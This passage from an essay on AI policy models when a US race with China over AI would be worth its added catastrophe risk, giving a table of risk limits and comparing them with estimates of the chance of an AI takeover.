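Its force also depends on timing. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Paul Christiano, who was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026, expects much faster progress within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research. If he is right, the Trump administration may make the most important decisions before its term ends in January 2029.

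Suppose the gap would be 20 points if those decisions came before January 2029 and 40 points if they came later. If the two are equally likely, the expected gap is 30 points. This average holds only if the president hands over power on time and his successor can reverse what he did. If AI let one president make his power permanent, no other administration would follow, so the distinction between administration and state would disappear.

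### What the size of the gap changes

The earlier formula gives the highest added risk of catastrophe at which racing is worthwhile. It depends on the chance p that the United States leads without racing, the increase q in that chance from racing, the value C of a Chinese-led outcome, and the gap G by which a US-led outcome is better. The table keeps p at 0.6 and C at 40. A gap of 10 represents the view that a Chinese lead would be only slightly worse than an American one. A gap of 30 is the original gap of 40, reduced by about a quarter to account for the dangers of an American lead. A gap of 60 assumes that an open society would reach a nearly ideal future, worth 100.

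| Increase in the chance of an American lead (q) | Gap of 10 | Gap of 30 | Gap of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.1% | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| 0.1 | 2.1% | 4.9% | 7.3% |
| 0.2 | 4.2% | 9.4% | 13.6% |
| 0.4 | 8.0% | 17.1% | 24.0% |

The limit is more sensitive to q than to the gap. With a gap of 30 and a q of 0.1, the limit is 4.9%. Doubling q raises it to 9.4%, while doubling the gap raises it only to 7.3%. How much racing would improve the American chances of leading therefore deserves at least as much argument as how bad a Chinese lead would be. The chance of leading without racing, p, matters little. With a gap of 30 and a q of 0.2, raising p from 0.4 to 0.8 lowers the limit from 10.3% to 8.6%.

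The limit depends on the size of the gap relative to C, so halving the value of a Chinese-led outcome has the same effect as doubling the gap. If a Chinese-led outcome were worth nothing, the limit would be q / (p + q), or 25% with a q of 0.2. A better American-led future would not raise it further, because a catastrophe would destroy that future too. Only someone who thinks permanent dictatorship is worse than extinction would accept a higher risk. With a Chinese-led outcome at −20 and an American-led one at 70, for example, the limit is about 35%.

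People disagree most about the risk to compare with these limits. Christiano thinks that building AI as fast and as easily as possible would make an AI takeover roughly 50% likely. Suppose that holding back would reduce that risk to 40%. Racing then lowers the chance of avoiding a takeover from 60% to 50%, a loss of one sixth, so r is 16.7%. Only two of the 12 limits in the table are higher, and both assume that racing raises the chance of an American lead by 40 percentage points. Someone who thinks racing would raise the risk from 1% to 2% has an r of about 1% and would race in all 12 cases.

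If holding back reduced Christiano's 50% only to 45%, r would be 9.1%. With a q of 0.2, racing would then be barely worthwhile at a gap of 30, where the limit on r is 9.4%, but not at a gap of 25, where the limit is 8.3%.
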